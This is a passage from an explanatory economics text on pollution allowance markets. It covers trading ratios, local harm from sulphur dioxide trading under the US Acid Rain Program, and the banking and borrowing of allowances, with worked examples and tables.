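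State regulation gave utilities reasons to ignore the allowance market. Public utility commissions decide which costs a regulated company may pass on to its customers. To protect miners' jobs, some commissions in states with high-sulphur coal approved spending on scrubbers in advance, while leaving it unclear whether companies could recover the cost of other methods. In many states a utility could recover what it paid for an allowance only after using it. Congress also encouraged scrubbers, by giving 3.5 million bonus allowances to companies that installed them. A manager could easily choose a scrubber even when allowances were cheaper, because the company was more certain to recover the scrubber's cost from customers.

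Trading between companies was also thin at first. This was hard to see from the price, because only the companies that traded set it, and those that stayed out could have had much higher or lower costs. Carlson and colleagues calculated that if all plants had traded fully, marginal costs would have been $101 a ton in 1995 and $71 in 1996. Allowances sold for about $90, not far from those figures, but total spending was 51 percent above the minimum in 1995 and 59 percent above it in 1996.

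The market did improve, and significant trades between separate companies doubled every year through 1997. Judging by their choices, by 2002 state-regulated companies valued an allowance at $181, independent power producers at $142 and publicly owned plants at $152. Chan, Chupp and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these figures, and all were close to the market price of $150 to $200.

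### When tons do unequal harm

The trading described so far treats every ton the same, wherever a plant emits it. In *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* (1972), the economist W. David Montgomery compared permits to emit a given amount with permits to raise pollution by a given amount at one place, called a receptor, such as an air monitor in a city. Under the second kind, a plant whose smoke reaches five receptors needs permits for all five. Montgomery proved that a market in receptor permits meets the pollution limit at every receptor at the lowest cost, however the government first hands out the permits. He could prove this for emissions permits only under much stricter conditions on the initial allocation.

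Suppose each ton from plant A adds one unit of pollution in a city and two at a lake, while each ton from plant B adds three in the city and none at the lake. If a city permit costs $40 and a lake permit $10, emitting a ton costs A $60 and B $120. Each plant cuts emissions until its marginal cost of cutting equals the price it pays per ton. With the cost curves used earlier, both would cut 30 tons, and the cheapest way to protect the city and the lake would leave their marginal costs unequal. The two plants would face the same price per ton at all permit prices only if a ton from either had the same effect at every receptor, which is nearly true of carbon dioxide.

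Receptor permits are hard to use in practice. As Muller and Mendelsohn point out, each company would have to trade in a great many markets and understand how weather and chemistry carry its smoke to each receptor. A trading ratio is a simpler approximation. The regulator estimates the harm done by one more ton at each plant and sets exchange rates to match. If plants i and j do D<sub>i</sub> and D<sub>j</sub> of harm per ton, a trade leaves total harm unchanged when

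tons cut at i × D<sub>i</sub> = tons added at j × D<sub>j</sub>

Now suppose plant A is in open country, where a ton of emissions does $50 of harm, and plant B is just upwind of a city, where a ton does $150. The right trading ratio is then three to one, so B needs three of A's allowances to emit one more ton, and A can emit three tons with one of B's.

| Rule | A cuts | B cuts | Total emissions | Cost of cuts | Harm |
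|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 30 | 30 | 140 | $2,700 | $14,000 |
| One-to-one trading | 40 | 20 | 140 | $2,400 | $15,000 |
| Three-to-one trading | 21.8 | 32.7 | 145.5 | $2,618 | $14,000 |

One-to-one trading saves $300 in costs but adds $1,000 of harm. With the ratio, the trade reverses, so A buys from B and pollution moves to the countryside. This saves only $82, but total harm does not increase. Total emissions rise by more than five tons, which would be a problem if a law or treaty fixes the number of tons.

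Real differences between places can be much larger than this. In a 2010 article for the Cato Institute, Muller and Mendelsohn estimated them using a computer model of emissions, air quality and health for the whole country. They ran the model, added one ton of one pollutant at one source, and ran it again. They counted the increase in national harm as the marginal damage of that ton. They repeated this for six pollutants at about 10,000 sources. By their estimates, it takes 2.5 tons of sulphur dioxide cut in Klamath County, Oregon, to make up for one ton emitted in Tyler County, Texas, and 50 tons to make up for one in Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City.

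### Where the sulphur went

Low-sulphur coal comes mostly from the West, while most people live in the East. Eastern plants therefore tended to have both higher abatement costs and more people breathing their smoke. When the plants with the highest abatement costs also do the most damage per ton, one-to-one trading moves allowances to them.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues measured this for 2002, using a later version of the same kind of model and valuing each death at $6 million. One of their two comparisons was between actual trading and a uniform standard that gave the same total emissions from the 761 older coal units. Trading caused $170 million less harm, a difference of 0.18 percent, or about 25 deaths. Some areas did better under trading and others under the uniform standard, but most of the smoke reached densely populated places either way.

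That comparison leaves out much of the trading, because the 761 units had bought large numbers of allowances from plants outside the group. They emitted almost 7 million tons with about 5 million allowances for the year, and purchases covered two-thirds of the gap. Many of the sellers were newer plants that already had to meet strict federal standards and so had spare allowances. The second comparison therefore covered every unit in the programme. It compared actual emissions with a case without trading, in which each unit emitted exactly its 2002 allowances plus whatever it had drawn from its own bank. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases. With trading, harm was $2.1 billion (1.8 percent) higher, which is about 386 extra deaths that year.

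This figure depends on the assumptions. It falls to $750 million if a death is valued at $2 million, and rises to $3.4 billion if particles are assumed to have a larger effect on death rates. Trading increased the harm under every set of assumptions tested. The damage rose by 5 to 10 percent in central and eastern Pennsylvania, northern Virginia and most of Maryland, and fell across much of the West.

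Chan, Chupp and colleagues warn against comparing the $200 million saving with the $2.1 billion of harm to conclude that trading was a mistake, because the saving covers only 761 units and the harm covers all units. Other units may have saved money too, and the sellers of allowances also gained. The case without trading is also artificial, because it assumes that clean plants emit everything their allowances permit, although many had no reason to or would have broken other rules by doing so. If they had left the allowances unused, emissions without trading would have been lower, and trading would look worse for health.

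Schmalensee and Stavins nevertheless say that the programme created no significant hot spots. Both findings can be true, because power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004. A place could therefore have cleaner air than before the programme and still have dirtier air than it would have had without trading. Whether Maryland had a hot spot depends on which of these two baselines is used. The baseline without trading is the relevant one for choosing between trading rules, and 386 deaths a year is a serious harm even in a programme that prevented many more.

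### One-to-one trading, ratios and local limits

One-to-one trading is attractive mainly because every allowance is the same. A buyer can take one from any seller without asking where it came from, so there are many possible partners, a single price and little paperwork. If the regulator divides the country into zones and allows trading only within each, some zones may have very few traders, and a small market is easier to manipulate. Pollution also drifts from one zone to another.

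The regulator can use ratios without breaking up the market in this way by giving each plant a weight and keeping one kind of allowance. A plant with a weight of three surrenders three allowances per ton, and everyone still trades the same allowance at the same price. But the regulator can expect disputes, because each weight affects how much a plant pays. At $160 per allowance, a plant that emits 50,000 tons a year would pay another $8 million a year if its weight rose from one to two. Its owner would have good reason to hire experts and lawyers to challenge the model.

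Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, estimated that trading ratios based on marginal damage would save $310–940 million a year in the sulphur market. That range is wide, and in 2012 Muller and Mendelsohn published a correction to the paper's mortality rates. Fraas and Lutter (2012), in a comment with the same title, accept the appeal of damage-based regulation but argue that damage estimates for individual sources are not ready for regulatory use.

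Still, a one-to-one rule also relies on an estimate, that a ton does equal harm everywhere. For sulphur dioxide this is clearly wrong, perhaps by a factor of 50 at the extremes. Only errors that affect some places more than others distort the ratios. If the model's value for a death is twice what it should be, for example, all the damages double and the ratios stay the same. A few coarse weights, say for plants upwind of large cities, plants near smaller towns and remote plants, would probably capture much of the benefit and leave less to argue over. But a single weight can't reflect two different kinds of harm. Weights based on human health would do little for lakes in thinly populated areas, which were the original reason for the programme.

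Local limits are a simpler safeguard. Under the Acid Rain Program, plants had to comply with the national air-quality standards and their state's own emission limits, however many allowances they bought. Such limits prevent the worst concentrations without comparing one place with another. But trades can still add harm below the limits, and the harm that Chan, Chupp and colleagues measured arose while these limits were in force.

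For a pollutant like carbon dioxide, one-to-one trading is clearly right. For a pollutant with local effects, a regulator should check before the market opens whether the plants with high abatement costs are near many people. If they are, the case for trading ratios is strong. If the cheap cuts are near the cities, one-to-one trading will tend to reduce harm even without them.

### When a transfer leaves total harm unchanged

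A one-to-one transfer of allowances leaves total harm unchanged only if an extra ton does the same harm at the buyer's plant as at the seller's. If the harm per ton differs, a trading ratio that correctly accounts for the difference can keep total harm unchanged. Both cases also require some further conditions.

For trading to leave total harm unchanged, the harm per ton has to stay about the same as emissions move. Suppose two identical towns each have a plant that emits 70 tons, and the harm in each town equals the square of its emissions. Total harm is 4,900 + 4,900 = 9,800. If one plant sells ten allowances to the other, the plants emit 60 and 80 tons, and total harm becomes 3,600 + 6,400 = 10,000. Harm rises even though total emissions are the same, because each additional ton in a town does more harm than the one before. A fixed trading ratio fails in the same way if trades are large.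 It also fails if the harm from one plant depends on what nearby plants emit, since the ratio would then have to change with every trade.

A sale moves a ton of emissions from one place to another if the seller would otherwise have used the allowance, but adds a ton if the seller would have let it expire. Over-allocation therefore makes trading more harmful as well as loosening the cap. The newer American plants with allowances to spare show that a holder can have a surplus without having cut emissions in response to the programme. Where holders can save allowances, the sale may instead replace a ton that the seller would have emitted years later.

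Finally, the regulator has to measure both plants' emissions equally well. If the seller's monitor reads 10 percent too low, the seller can appear to have spare allowances that it actually needs to cover its own emissions.

Even a transfer that meets all these conditions keeps only the total the same. People near the seller breathe cleaner air, people near the buyer breathe dirtier air, and the payment goes from one company to the other. Receptor permits would protect each place separately, but they would make the market much more complicated. A trading ratio doesn't protect each place, so a regulator who uses one has decided that a gain in one town can make up for an equal loss in another.

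## Banking: saving allowances for later years

A plant owner who can save allowances has to compare the cost of cutting a ton of emissions this year with the cost of cutting one next year, allowing for the interest that unspent money could earn. At 5 percent interest, $100 kept this year becomes $105 next year. Cutting an extra ton now and saving the allowance therefore pays if the same cut would cost more than 1.05 times as much next year.

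### The interest-rate rule

Suppose a plant would emit u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> tons in two successive years without any cuts, and receives A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> allowances. If it saves s allowances from the first year for the second, it has to cut

q<sub>1</sub> = u<sub>1</sub> − A<sub>1</sub> + s in year one, and q<sub>2</sub> = u<sub>2</sub> − A<sub>2</sub> − s in year two

With an interest rate of r, its total cost in year-one money is

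C(q<sub>1</sub>) + C(q<sub>2</sub>) ÷ (1 + r)

Saving one more allowance raises the first term by the marginal abatement cost in year one. It lowers the second term by the marginal abatement cost in year two, divided by 1 + r. The plant keeps saving until these two amounts are equal. In a market, each year's marginal abatement cost also equals that year's allowance price, p, so

p<sub>2</sub> = (1 + r) × p<sub>1</sub> if s is more than zero

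p<sub>2</sub> ≤ (1 + r) × p<sub>1</sub> if s is zero

When s is zero, owners may want to use some of next year's allowances now, but banking only lets them save allowances for later. The price can then rise more slowly than the interest rate, stay flat or fall.

Speculators would produce the same result. If they expect the price to rise by 10 percent when the interest rate is 5 percent, they buy and hold allowances, which raises today's price and adds to next year's supply. If they expect a rise of only 2 percent, they sell, which lowers today's price, but they can't lower it further once they have sold all their allowances.

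*A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing* (Rubin, 1996) models a market that runs continuously over many years. According to a survey by Hasegawa and Salant (2015), *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, Rubin showed that the allowance price rises at the rate of interest if companies can both bank and borrow, and more slowly whenever companies want to borrow but a ban prevents it.

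### A two-year example

A plant would emit 100 tons a year without cuts. It holds 80 allowances for year one and 40 for year two. Cutting q tons costs q² dollars, so its marginal abatement cost is 2q dollars per ton. The interest rate is 5 percent.

Without banking, it has to cut 20 tons in the first year and 60 in the second. With banking, it still has to cut 80 tons in total, but it can make more of the cuts in the first year. Its total cost is lowest when 2q<sub>2</sub> = 1.05 × 2q<sub>1</sub>. Since q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> = 80, it cuts about 39 tons in the first year and 41 in the second.

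| | Cuts, year 1 | Cuts, year 2 | Emissions, year 1 | Emissions, year 2 | Marginal cost, year 1 | Marginal cost, year 2 | Total cost in year-one money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No banking | 20 | 60 | 80 | 40 | $40 | $120 | $3,829 |
| Banking | 39 | 41 | 61 | 59 | $78 | $82 | $3,122 |

The plant banks about 19 allowances, which saves it $707, or 18 percent of its costs. If it had received the 40 allowances first and the 80 afterwards, the right to bank would have been worthless, because it would have cut 60 tons and then 20, and its marginal cost would have fallen from $120 to $40.

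### A loose cap followed by a tight one

The Acid Rain Program gave utilities a reason to save allowances, because everyone knew from 1990 that the limits would tighten in 2000. Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, modelled such a market. In the model, utilities that can bank allowances cut emissions by more than required in the first phase and use the saved allowances in the second. The price rises at the rate of interest until the saved allowances run out, and after that only as fast as growing electricity demand pushes it up. Without banking, the price would jump on the day the cap tightened.

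In the simplest version, emissions without cuts stay at u tons a year and marginal cost is proportional to the size of the cut. The second phase provides a allowances a year, and the first phase provides X more in total than it would have at that rate. The year in which the bank runs out, T, then satisfies

rT − 1 + e<sup>−rT</sup> = r × X ÷ (u − a)

This follows because companies must have used every allowance issued so far when the bank runs out, and the price at that moment must equal the marginal cost of meeting the second-phase cap without saved allowances.

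Suppose an industry would otherwise emit 10 million tons a year and receives 8 million allowances a year for five years, then 4 million a year. At 5 percent interest, it starts by cutting 3.2 million tons a year, although the cap requires only 2 million. The bank reaches 8.0 million at the end of year five and lasts until late in year 13. At 10 percent interest, the bank peaks at only 5.1 million and runs out in year ten, because owners are less willing to spend money on early cuts. Whether a real bank of allowances is too large therefore depends a good deal on which interest rate its owners should have used.

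Real owners don't know future prices, so the rule describes the price they expect, and news can move the actual price at any time. Schennach also found that owners will hold some allowances even when they expect the price to rise more slowly than the interest rate. If demand falls unexpectedly, they can save more allowances, but if it rises unexpectedly, they can only use those they have already saved. A saved allowance therefore has some extra value as insurance when the bank might run out.

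### The bank of the Acid Rain Program

These figures for selected years, in millions of allowances or tons, come from EPA's *Acid Rain and Related Programs*, its progress report for 2006. Until 1999 they cover only the plants in the programme during Phase I.

| Year | Allowances issued | Emissions | Bank at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 1997 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| 1999 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 11.6 |
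| 2000 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| 2002 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| 2005 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| 2006 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 6.3 |

Utilities saved 30 percent of the allowances they received in Phase I. In *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking*, Ellerman and Montero (2005) estimate that utilities would have emitted 48 million tons over the five years without the programme. On that estimate, the cap of 38 million allowances required cuts of about 10 million tons, and utilities cut about 21 million. Overall, the bank therefore came from real cuts, whereas over-allocation may explain much of the surplus in the EU's first period.

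Congress enlarged the bank by issuing extra allowances, such as bonuses for scrubbers. *From Obstacle to Opportunity* (Aulisi, Dudek and colleagues, 2000), a report by the advocacy group Environmental Defense, calculated that Phase I emissions were 7.3 million tons below the basic allocations. The other 4.3 million saved allowances correspond to the extra ones Congress issued.

Nobody had predicted the size of the bank with any confidence. In 1994 the General Accounting Office forecast 2 million allowances by the end of Phase I. The electricity industry's research institute had forecast 5 to 10 million in 1993, and a consultancy's 1995 forecast of 15 million caused a small sensation.

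The best sign that utilities were planning ahead is how little their emissions fell when the cap tightened. In *Lessons from Phase 2 Compliance with the U.S. Acid Rain Program*, Ellerman followed 374 units that had been in the programme throughout Phase I. Between 1999 and 2000, their allowances fell by 56 percent but their emissions fell by only 8 percent. The utilities had already made most of the cuts and could cover the difference with allowances they had saved.

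### Was the bank too large?

In the late 1990s many observers, including Ellerman and Montero, thought that utilities had saved too many allowances. Allowances had turned out much cheaper than utilities had planned for, but by then many utilities had built scrubbers, which accounted for almost half of the early emissions cuts, and others had signed multi-year contracts for low-sulphur coal. It seemed that utilities had cut emissions too much by mistake, couldn't undo it, and were banking the allowances they didn't need.

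To test this, Ellerman and Montero calculated the cheapest path of cuts over the whole life of the bank and compared the result with what utilities did. Their model works like Schennach's, with these figures for the American programme:

- an average of 7.62 million allowances a year in Phase I and 9.39 million in Phase II
- initial emissions without the programme of 9.07 million tons from Phase I units and 15.79 million from all units, growing by 0.65 percent a year
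- marginal costs that rise in proportion to the tons cut, with Phase I units making 83 percent of the cuts once every plant is included
- an interest rate of 4 percent after inflation

Ellerman and Montero spent most effort on the interest rate. Investors demand a higher return from an asset that tends to lose value when the stock market falls. The two compared monthly returns on allowances with returns on American shares from 1994 to 2003 and found no significant relationship. Utilities should therefore have used roughly the return on safe government bonds, which was between 2 and 5 percent after inflation when they were making their plans. In an earlier version of the study, *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*, Ellerman and Montero suggest that most utilities probably used a higher rate suited to building power stations. The bank would have looked too large at that rate.

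With these figures, the model's bank closely follows the real one up to the end of 1999. In 2000–02, utilities drew 3.2 million allowances from the bank, fewer than the 4.8 million the model predicts, or the 4.35 million it predicts after allowing for falling interest rates. Ellerman and Montero think allowance owners had come to expect higher demand. Without the programme, emissions would have been growing by an estimated 1.6 percent a year, natural gas had become expensive, and politicians were discussing a tighter cap. This explanation is plausible, but nobody observed those expectations directly.

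The model also shows why a bad forecast need not produce a bad bank. Ellerman and Montero changed the initial level of emissions without the programme and recalculated the cheapest plan:

| Emissions without the programme | Allowance price, 1995 | Tons cut, 1995 | Allowances saved, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent higher | $162 | 5.41 million | 2.11 million |
| As estimated | $107 | 3.57 million | 2.09 million |
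| 20 percent lower | $54 | 1.81 million | 2.15 million |

Higher emissions change the allowance price and the size of the cuts a great deal, but they hardly change the number of allowances saved. Owners save allowances because cuts will cost more in Phase II than in Phase I. Higher emissions raise the cost in both phases, so the difference in cost stays about the same. This result depends on which plants joined in each phase, and Ellerman and Montero warn that it may not hold in other programmes.

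It also requires that owners can reverse some of their cuts when they discover the mistake. Scrubbers were permanent, but utilities could buy less low-sulphur coal. Cuts from switching coal at Phase I units rose from 2.2 million tons in 1995 to 3.6 million in 2002 as allowances became more expensive, while cuts from scrubbers rose only slightly. Ellerman and Montero infer that utilities had cancelled much of their planned switching in 1995. The mistake still cost money because some scrubbers were installed too early, but most of the cost came from the choice of method, not the size of the bank.

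Ellerman and Montero conclude that banking was "reasonably efficient", and the evidence supports about that much, but the test is lenient. Ellerman reports that with interest rates of 3 to 5 percent and emissions growth of 0 to 1.25 percent, any bank from 9.5 to 13.5 million allowances at the end of 1999 would be consistent with the model. The test also covers only the total bank, so some companies could have saved far too many allowances and others too few.

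Allowance prices rose by nearly 20 percent a year from their low of $70 in early 1996 to an average of $185 in 2001, much faster than any safe rate of interest. Measured from EPA's first auction in 1993, when allowances sold for $131, the rise was only about 4 percent a year. Neither figure suggests that utilities saved too much, and anyone who had foreseen the rise after 1996 would have saved more.

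### Earlier cuts and a cushion for the price

Banking roughly doubled the cuts made in Phase I, so people had cleaner air several years before the law required it. Utilities later used some of the banked allowances to emit more, but more than half were still unused at the end of 2005.

Saved allowances also steady the price. When emissions are unexpectedly low, owners who expect to need allowances later buy the spare ones, and when emissions are unexpectedly high, they can use their savings instead of buying at a high price. Hasegawa and Salant describe simulations by Harrison Fell and colleagues in which banking made prices less volatile. This effect is weakest when the bank is nearly empty, because few saved allowances are left to meet a sudden rise in demand.

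Banking can even keep the price above zero when the current cap is too loose to require any cuts. In the bottom row of the table above, Phase I units would have emitted about 7.3 million tons without reductions, less than the 7.6 million tons of allowances issued in an average year. In the model they still cut 1.8 million tons in 1995, and an allowance costs $54, because allowances can be saved for use under the tighter Phase II cap. First-period European allowances became worthless in similar circumstances because holders couldn't carry them forward.

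Banked allowances may also give companies a reason to defend the cap. A company with many of them loses money if the government abolishes the programme or loosens later limits, and gains if it tightens those limits while still honouring old allowances. In 2004, when EPA was moving towards a much tighter cap in the eastern states, the roughly 7 million banked allowances tripled in price. It is hard to say how much such gains change companies' lobbying. Most utilities also burned coal, and a tighter cap would raise their costs for years after they had used up their banked allowances.

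### A large stock that holders can use at once

In 2000, new and saved allowances together came to 21.6 million. Without the programme, the plants would have emitted about 17 million tons a year. Under the allowance rules alone, they could have made no emissions cuts that year and still had several million allowances left.

They emitted 11.2 million tons instead, because using an allowance in 2000 meant giving up its value in later years. This incentive is good protection as long as holders expect their allowances to keep their value and don't all need them at the same time. If they learn that saved allowances will soon expire, they have a strong reason to use them before then. A heatwave or a shortage of natural gas could also make many plants burn more coal in the same months. The rise in allowance prices would discourage some plants from using their saved allowances, but it wouldn't set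 a maximum on emissions. A regulator who needs a maximum has to add a separate limit on yearly emissions or on the use of saved allowances.

A large bank can also weaken later caps. American utilities' yearly emissions did not fall below the Phase II cap until 2006 because the utilities were using allowances they had saved by making extra cuts earlier. When a bank comes from over-allocation instead, each saved allowance permits an extra ton later without an earlier cut to offset it.

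Banking keeps the allowance price up when a cap is too loose, because companies can use spare allowances later. They therefore still have a reason to cut emissions, but the surplus created by the regulator's mistake also carries over into later periods. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how large the surplus is relative to the cuts that later caps require. If it equals a few months of those cuts, it is probably acceptable in exchange for a steady market. A surplus equal to several years of cuts could postpone any real reduction for that long, so the EU had a reasonable case for barring carry-over.

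### Pollutants that accumulate and pollutants that do harm quickly

Suppose a plant receives 60 allowances a year for six years. It emits 50 tons in each of the first five years, then uses the allowances it saved to emit 100 tons in the sixth. Its total is 350 tons, within the 360 allowances. If the pollutant is carbon dioxide, the high emissions in the sixth year hardly matter, because the harm depends on the total. But if the pollutant makes people ill only when emissions exceed 70 tons a year, all the harm occurs in the sixth year, and the lower emissions in earlier years don't offset it.

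For a pollutant that accumulates, banking usually helps slightly, because a tonne saved in one year and emitted ten years later is absent from the air for those ten years. One-for-one banking still isn't exactly right, since Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, show that the best exchange rate between years depends on how the harm from an extra tonne changes over time and how quickly the gas leaves the atmosphere. But as Hasegawa and Salant point out, a regulator would need to know a great deal about future harm and costs to set that rate. For carbon dioxide, the error from a one-for-one rule is probably small compared with the uncertainty in estimates of both.

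With short-lived pollutants, the harm depends on how owners use their saved allowances. When a cap is about to tighten, banking tends to even out emissions, as in the two-year example, where 80 and 40 tons become 61 and 59. This prevents harm if it begins at 70 tons a year, but if it begins at 50, the plant exceeds the safe level in both years, by 11 and 9 tons, instead of in one year by 30. The danger is greatest when many owners draw on a large bank in the same year or in the same place. Because owners can also sell saved allowances, a cut in one state can lead to extra emissions in another several years later. Burtraw and Mansur estimated in *The Effects of Trading and Banking in the SO2 Allowance Market* that trading, banking or both would change emissions in some states by more than 20 percent.

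Andrew Yates and Mark Cronshaw, whose work Hasegawa and Salant review, derived a more general test of whether a regulator who doesn't know companies' costs should let them move emissions between years. Allowing this lowers companies' costs but makes each year's emissions harder to predict. In Yates and Cronshaw's two-period model, it is worthwhile if the harm from one more ton rises less steeply with emissions than the cost of cutting one more ton rises with cuts. Carbon dioxide easily meets this condition, because one year's emissions barely change the harm from the next ton. A pollutant with a dangerous threshold may not meet it, because the harm from one more ton can rise very steeply.

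Regulators have partly followed this reasoning. California's carbon market and the one in the northeastern states allow unlimited banking. RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market in nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, has no general right to bank. A market in nitrogen oxides in the eastern United States allowed banking but penalized heavy banking.

Sulphur dioxide doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it leaves the air quickly but the acid it produces can damage lakes and soils over many years. Aulisi and colleagues say that policymakers chose a cumulative goal with unrestricted banking because winds spread the gas over large areas. That choice was reasonable for a law about acid rain, but it is harder to justify for the health of people living downwind. Ellerman and Montero's test doesn't resolve this concern, because it measures how well utilities spread their costs over time and leaves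 out the harm from each year's emissions. In practice, banking did little harm of this kind, since utilities used their saved allowances gradually and emissions stayed far below what they would have been without the programme.

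## Borrowing: using future allowances now

A plant owner who expects cuts to be cheaper next year would rather emit more now and make up for it later. In the two-year cost model used for banking, borrowing b allowances is the same as saving a negative number of them. The plant then has to cut

q<sub>1</sub> = u<sub>1</sub> − A<sub>1</sub> − b in year one, and q<sub>2</sub> = u<sub>2</sub> − A<sub>2</sub> + b in year two

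A company borrows until one more ton of cuts costs the same in the current year as in the year it borrows from, after allowing for interest. Borrowing therefore saves money for the same reason banking does. Regulators nevertheless ban or tightly limit borrowing in most programmes, largely because a company that banks allowances has already cut its emissions, while a borrower has only promised to.

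### What a plant gains by borrowing

Suppose the plant in the two-year banking example receives its allowances in the opposite order, with 40 for year one and 80 for year two. Cutting q tons still costs it q² dollars. The regulator might choose this order if it expects new equipment to be ready by the second year.

Without borrowing, it has to cut 60 tons in the first year and 20 in the second, at a total cost of $3,981 in year-one money. If it can borrow freely, it uses about 21 of the second year's allowances early, cuts 39 tons and then 41, and pays $3,122.

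The regulator could get the same result without borrowing by issuing 80 allowances in the first year and 40 in the second, and letting the plant bank them. Hasegawa and Salant point out that if borrowing is impossible, the timing of the allocation can affect how cheaply a market meets its overall limit. Under a cap that tightens over the years, most companies want to save allowances anyway, so a ban on borrowing adds little to their costs. The ban adds more when something unexpected happens, such as a cold winter that uses up everyone's allowances.

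### Why companies would emit too much too early

Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, compared the emissions companies would choose if they could move allowances freely between years with the emissions that would be best for society. They found that in many cases companies would emit too much in the early years and too little later.

Some pollutants do their harm soon after they are emitted. A company that delays cutting a ton of such a pollutant for a year earns a year's interest on the money it would have spent, but doesn't pay for the harm coming a year earlier. A regulator who counted both the interest and the earlier harm would compare the cost of cutting a ton with the harm a ton does in the same year. If neither the cost nor the harm changes over time, the best plan is to cut the same amount every year.

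Companies that can trade one for one across years instead let their marginal costs rise at the rate of interest. The effect is small in the example, where the plant emits 61 tons and then 59, but much larger over a long programme. If marginal cost is proportional to the size of the cut, a company facing 5 percent interest plans cuts 4.3 times as large 30 years from now as today. According to Hasegawa and Salant, Kling and Rubin suggested that such a market could leave society worse off than no regulation.

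This objection is weaker for greenhouse gases, which do harm by accumulating. Ita Falk and Robert Mendelsohn, whose work Hasegawa and Salant review, found that cuts in greenhouse gases should ideally grow over time, so some of the delay that companies would choose is justified.

### Repayment ratios

Kling and Rubin's remedy, which they call modified banking, is to charge interest in allowances. At a 5 percent interest rate, a company that borrows one allowance owes 1.05 a year later, and a company that saves one receives 1.05. If R is the number of allowances repaid for each one borrowed, a plant borrows until

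marginal cost in year one = R × marginal cost in year two ÷ (1 + r)

When R equals 1 + r, the interest charged in allowances cancels the interest earned on money, and marginal cost is the same in both years. The table shows the same plant under several ratios.

| Rule | Allowances borrowed | Emissions, year 1 | Emissions, year 2 | Total emissions | Total cost in year-one money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
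| No borrowing | 0 | 40.0 | 80.0 | 120.0 | $3,981 |
| Repay 1 for 1 | 21.0 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 120.0 | $3,122 |
| Repay 1.05 for 1 | 19.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 119.0 | $3,200 |
| Repay 1.3 for 1 | 13.5 | 53.5 | 62.4 | 115.9 | $3,505 |

At a ratio of 1.3, the plant saves $476 compared with a ban, and total emissions fall by about four tons. Reaching the same total emissions would cost less, about $3,446, if the regulator instead issued four fewer allowances and let the plant borrow one for one. The high ratio costs more because it discourages some worthwhile borrowing.

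Choosing the right ratio is difficult. Kling and Rubin warn that theirs works only if the harm from an extra ton rises steadily with emissions and this relationship stays the same from year to year. The regulator must also issue the right number of allowances. A regulator who knew enough to calculate the more complicated ratio in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions* could instead issue the best number of allowances each year and forbid both banking and borrowing. A modest interest charge is still a reasonable rough correction for early emissions, provided that borrowers repay.

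### Borrowers who never repay

A company that borrows allowances may go bankrupt or close its plant before it repays them. Whether this raises total emissions depends on how the regulator records the loan. If the regulator cancels a specific future allowance when the company borrows it, nobody can use that allowance later, so the default doesn't raise total emissions. If the regulator only records a debt to subtract from the company's future allocation, the debt may never be repaid. The regulator can then protect the cap by selling fewer allowances at auction, but taxpayers and other companies bear the cost.

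A high repayment ratio doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. It deters a healthy company, which expects to repay, much more than one that expects to be bankrupt by the time the debt is due. The companies most eager to borrow at a ratio of 1.3 could therefore be the most likely to default.

Insolvent companies have left emissions uncovered. Australia's Safeguard Mechanism sets a yearly emissions limit, called a baseline, for each large industrial site. The Clean Energy Regulator's *2024–25 Safeguard Mechanism data insights* (2026) reports that three facilities in one corporate group missed the April 2026 deadline, leaving 317,212 tonnes uncovered. One operator was in liquidation and the other two were in administration. These were ordinary shortfalls, not borrowed units, and they came to about 2 percent of emissions above baselines that year. The other 205 facilities complied.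 Default risk seems manageable when loans are short and small, but a company that could borrow several years' allowances might leave a much larger debt.

### Kyoto's 30 percent penalty and Canada's withdrawal

The Kyoto Protocol effectively treated shortfalls as forced loans. Under compliance rules its members adopted in 2005, a country that exceeded its limit for 2008–2012 would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allocation for every tonne of excess. It would also lose the right to sell allowances to other countries and have to submit a plan for returning to compliance.

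If a country repaid after five years, the 30 percent penalty would amount to 5.4 percent a year, close to an ordinary rate of interest. The penalty also depended on the country having a next allocation from which the tonnes could be deducted. Countries negotiated their own targets for each period, so a country with a debt could hold out for a looser target or refuse to accept any target.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they were well above that level when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave the treaty. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said complying would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, shortly before the period ended, and Canada never faced the deduction.

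The penalty wasn't the only reason Canada withdrew. Its government had long opposed the treaty, and the United States, its largest trading partner, had never joined. But the episode shows that a debt secured only on future allowances is worth little if the debtor can leave. This applies less directly to companies, because a power station can't withdraw from its country's laws. But its owner can still close it or move production abroad.

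### Debts as a reason to loosen the cap

Companies that owe allowances, unlike those that have saved them, gain when a government loosens a cap. In the example, the plant owes 21 allowances after borrowing one for one. If a looser cap reduced the second-year price from $82 to $40, repaying them would cost about $880 less. When many companies are in debt, the government also has to worry about what happens if they all need allowances at once.

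Alberola and Chevallier credit Grubb and Neuhoff with a version of this concern, that a very large debt might constrain negotiations over the next cap if companies could carry borrowed allowances from one European trading period to the next. In a theoretical study by Gary Biglaiser and colleagues, also covered in Hasegawa and Salant's review, a regulator who can't commit to a cap will want to revise it later, because the best number of allowances depends on what pollution-control equipment companies have already bought. Their model doesn't include borrowing, but a company that borrows instead of buying equipment makes such a revision more tempting.

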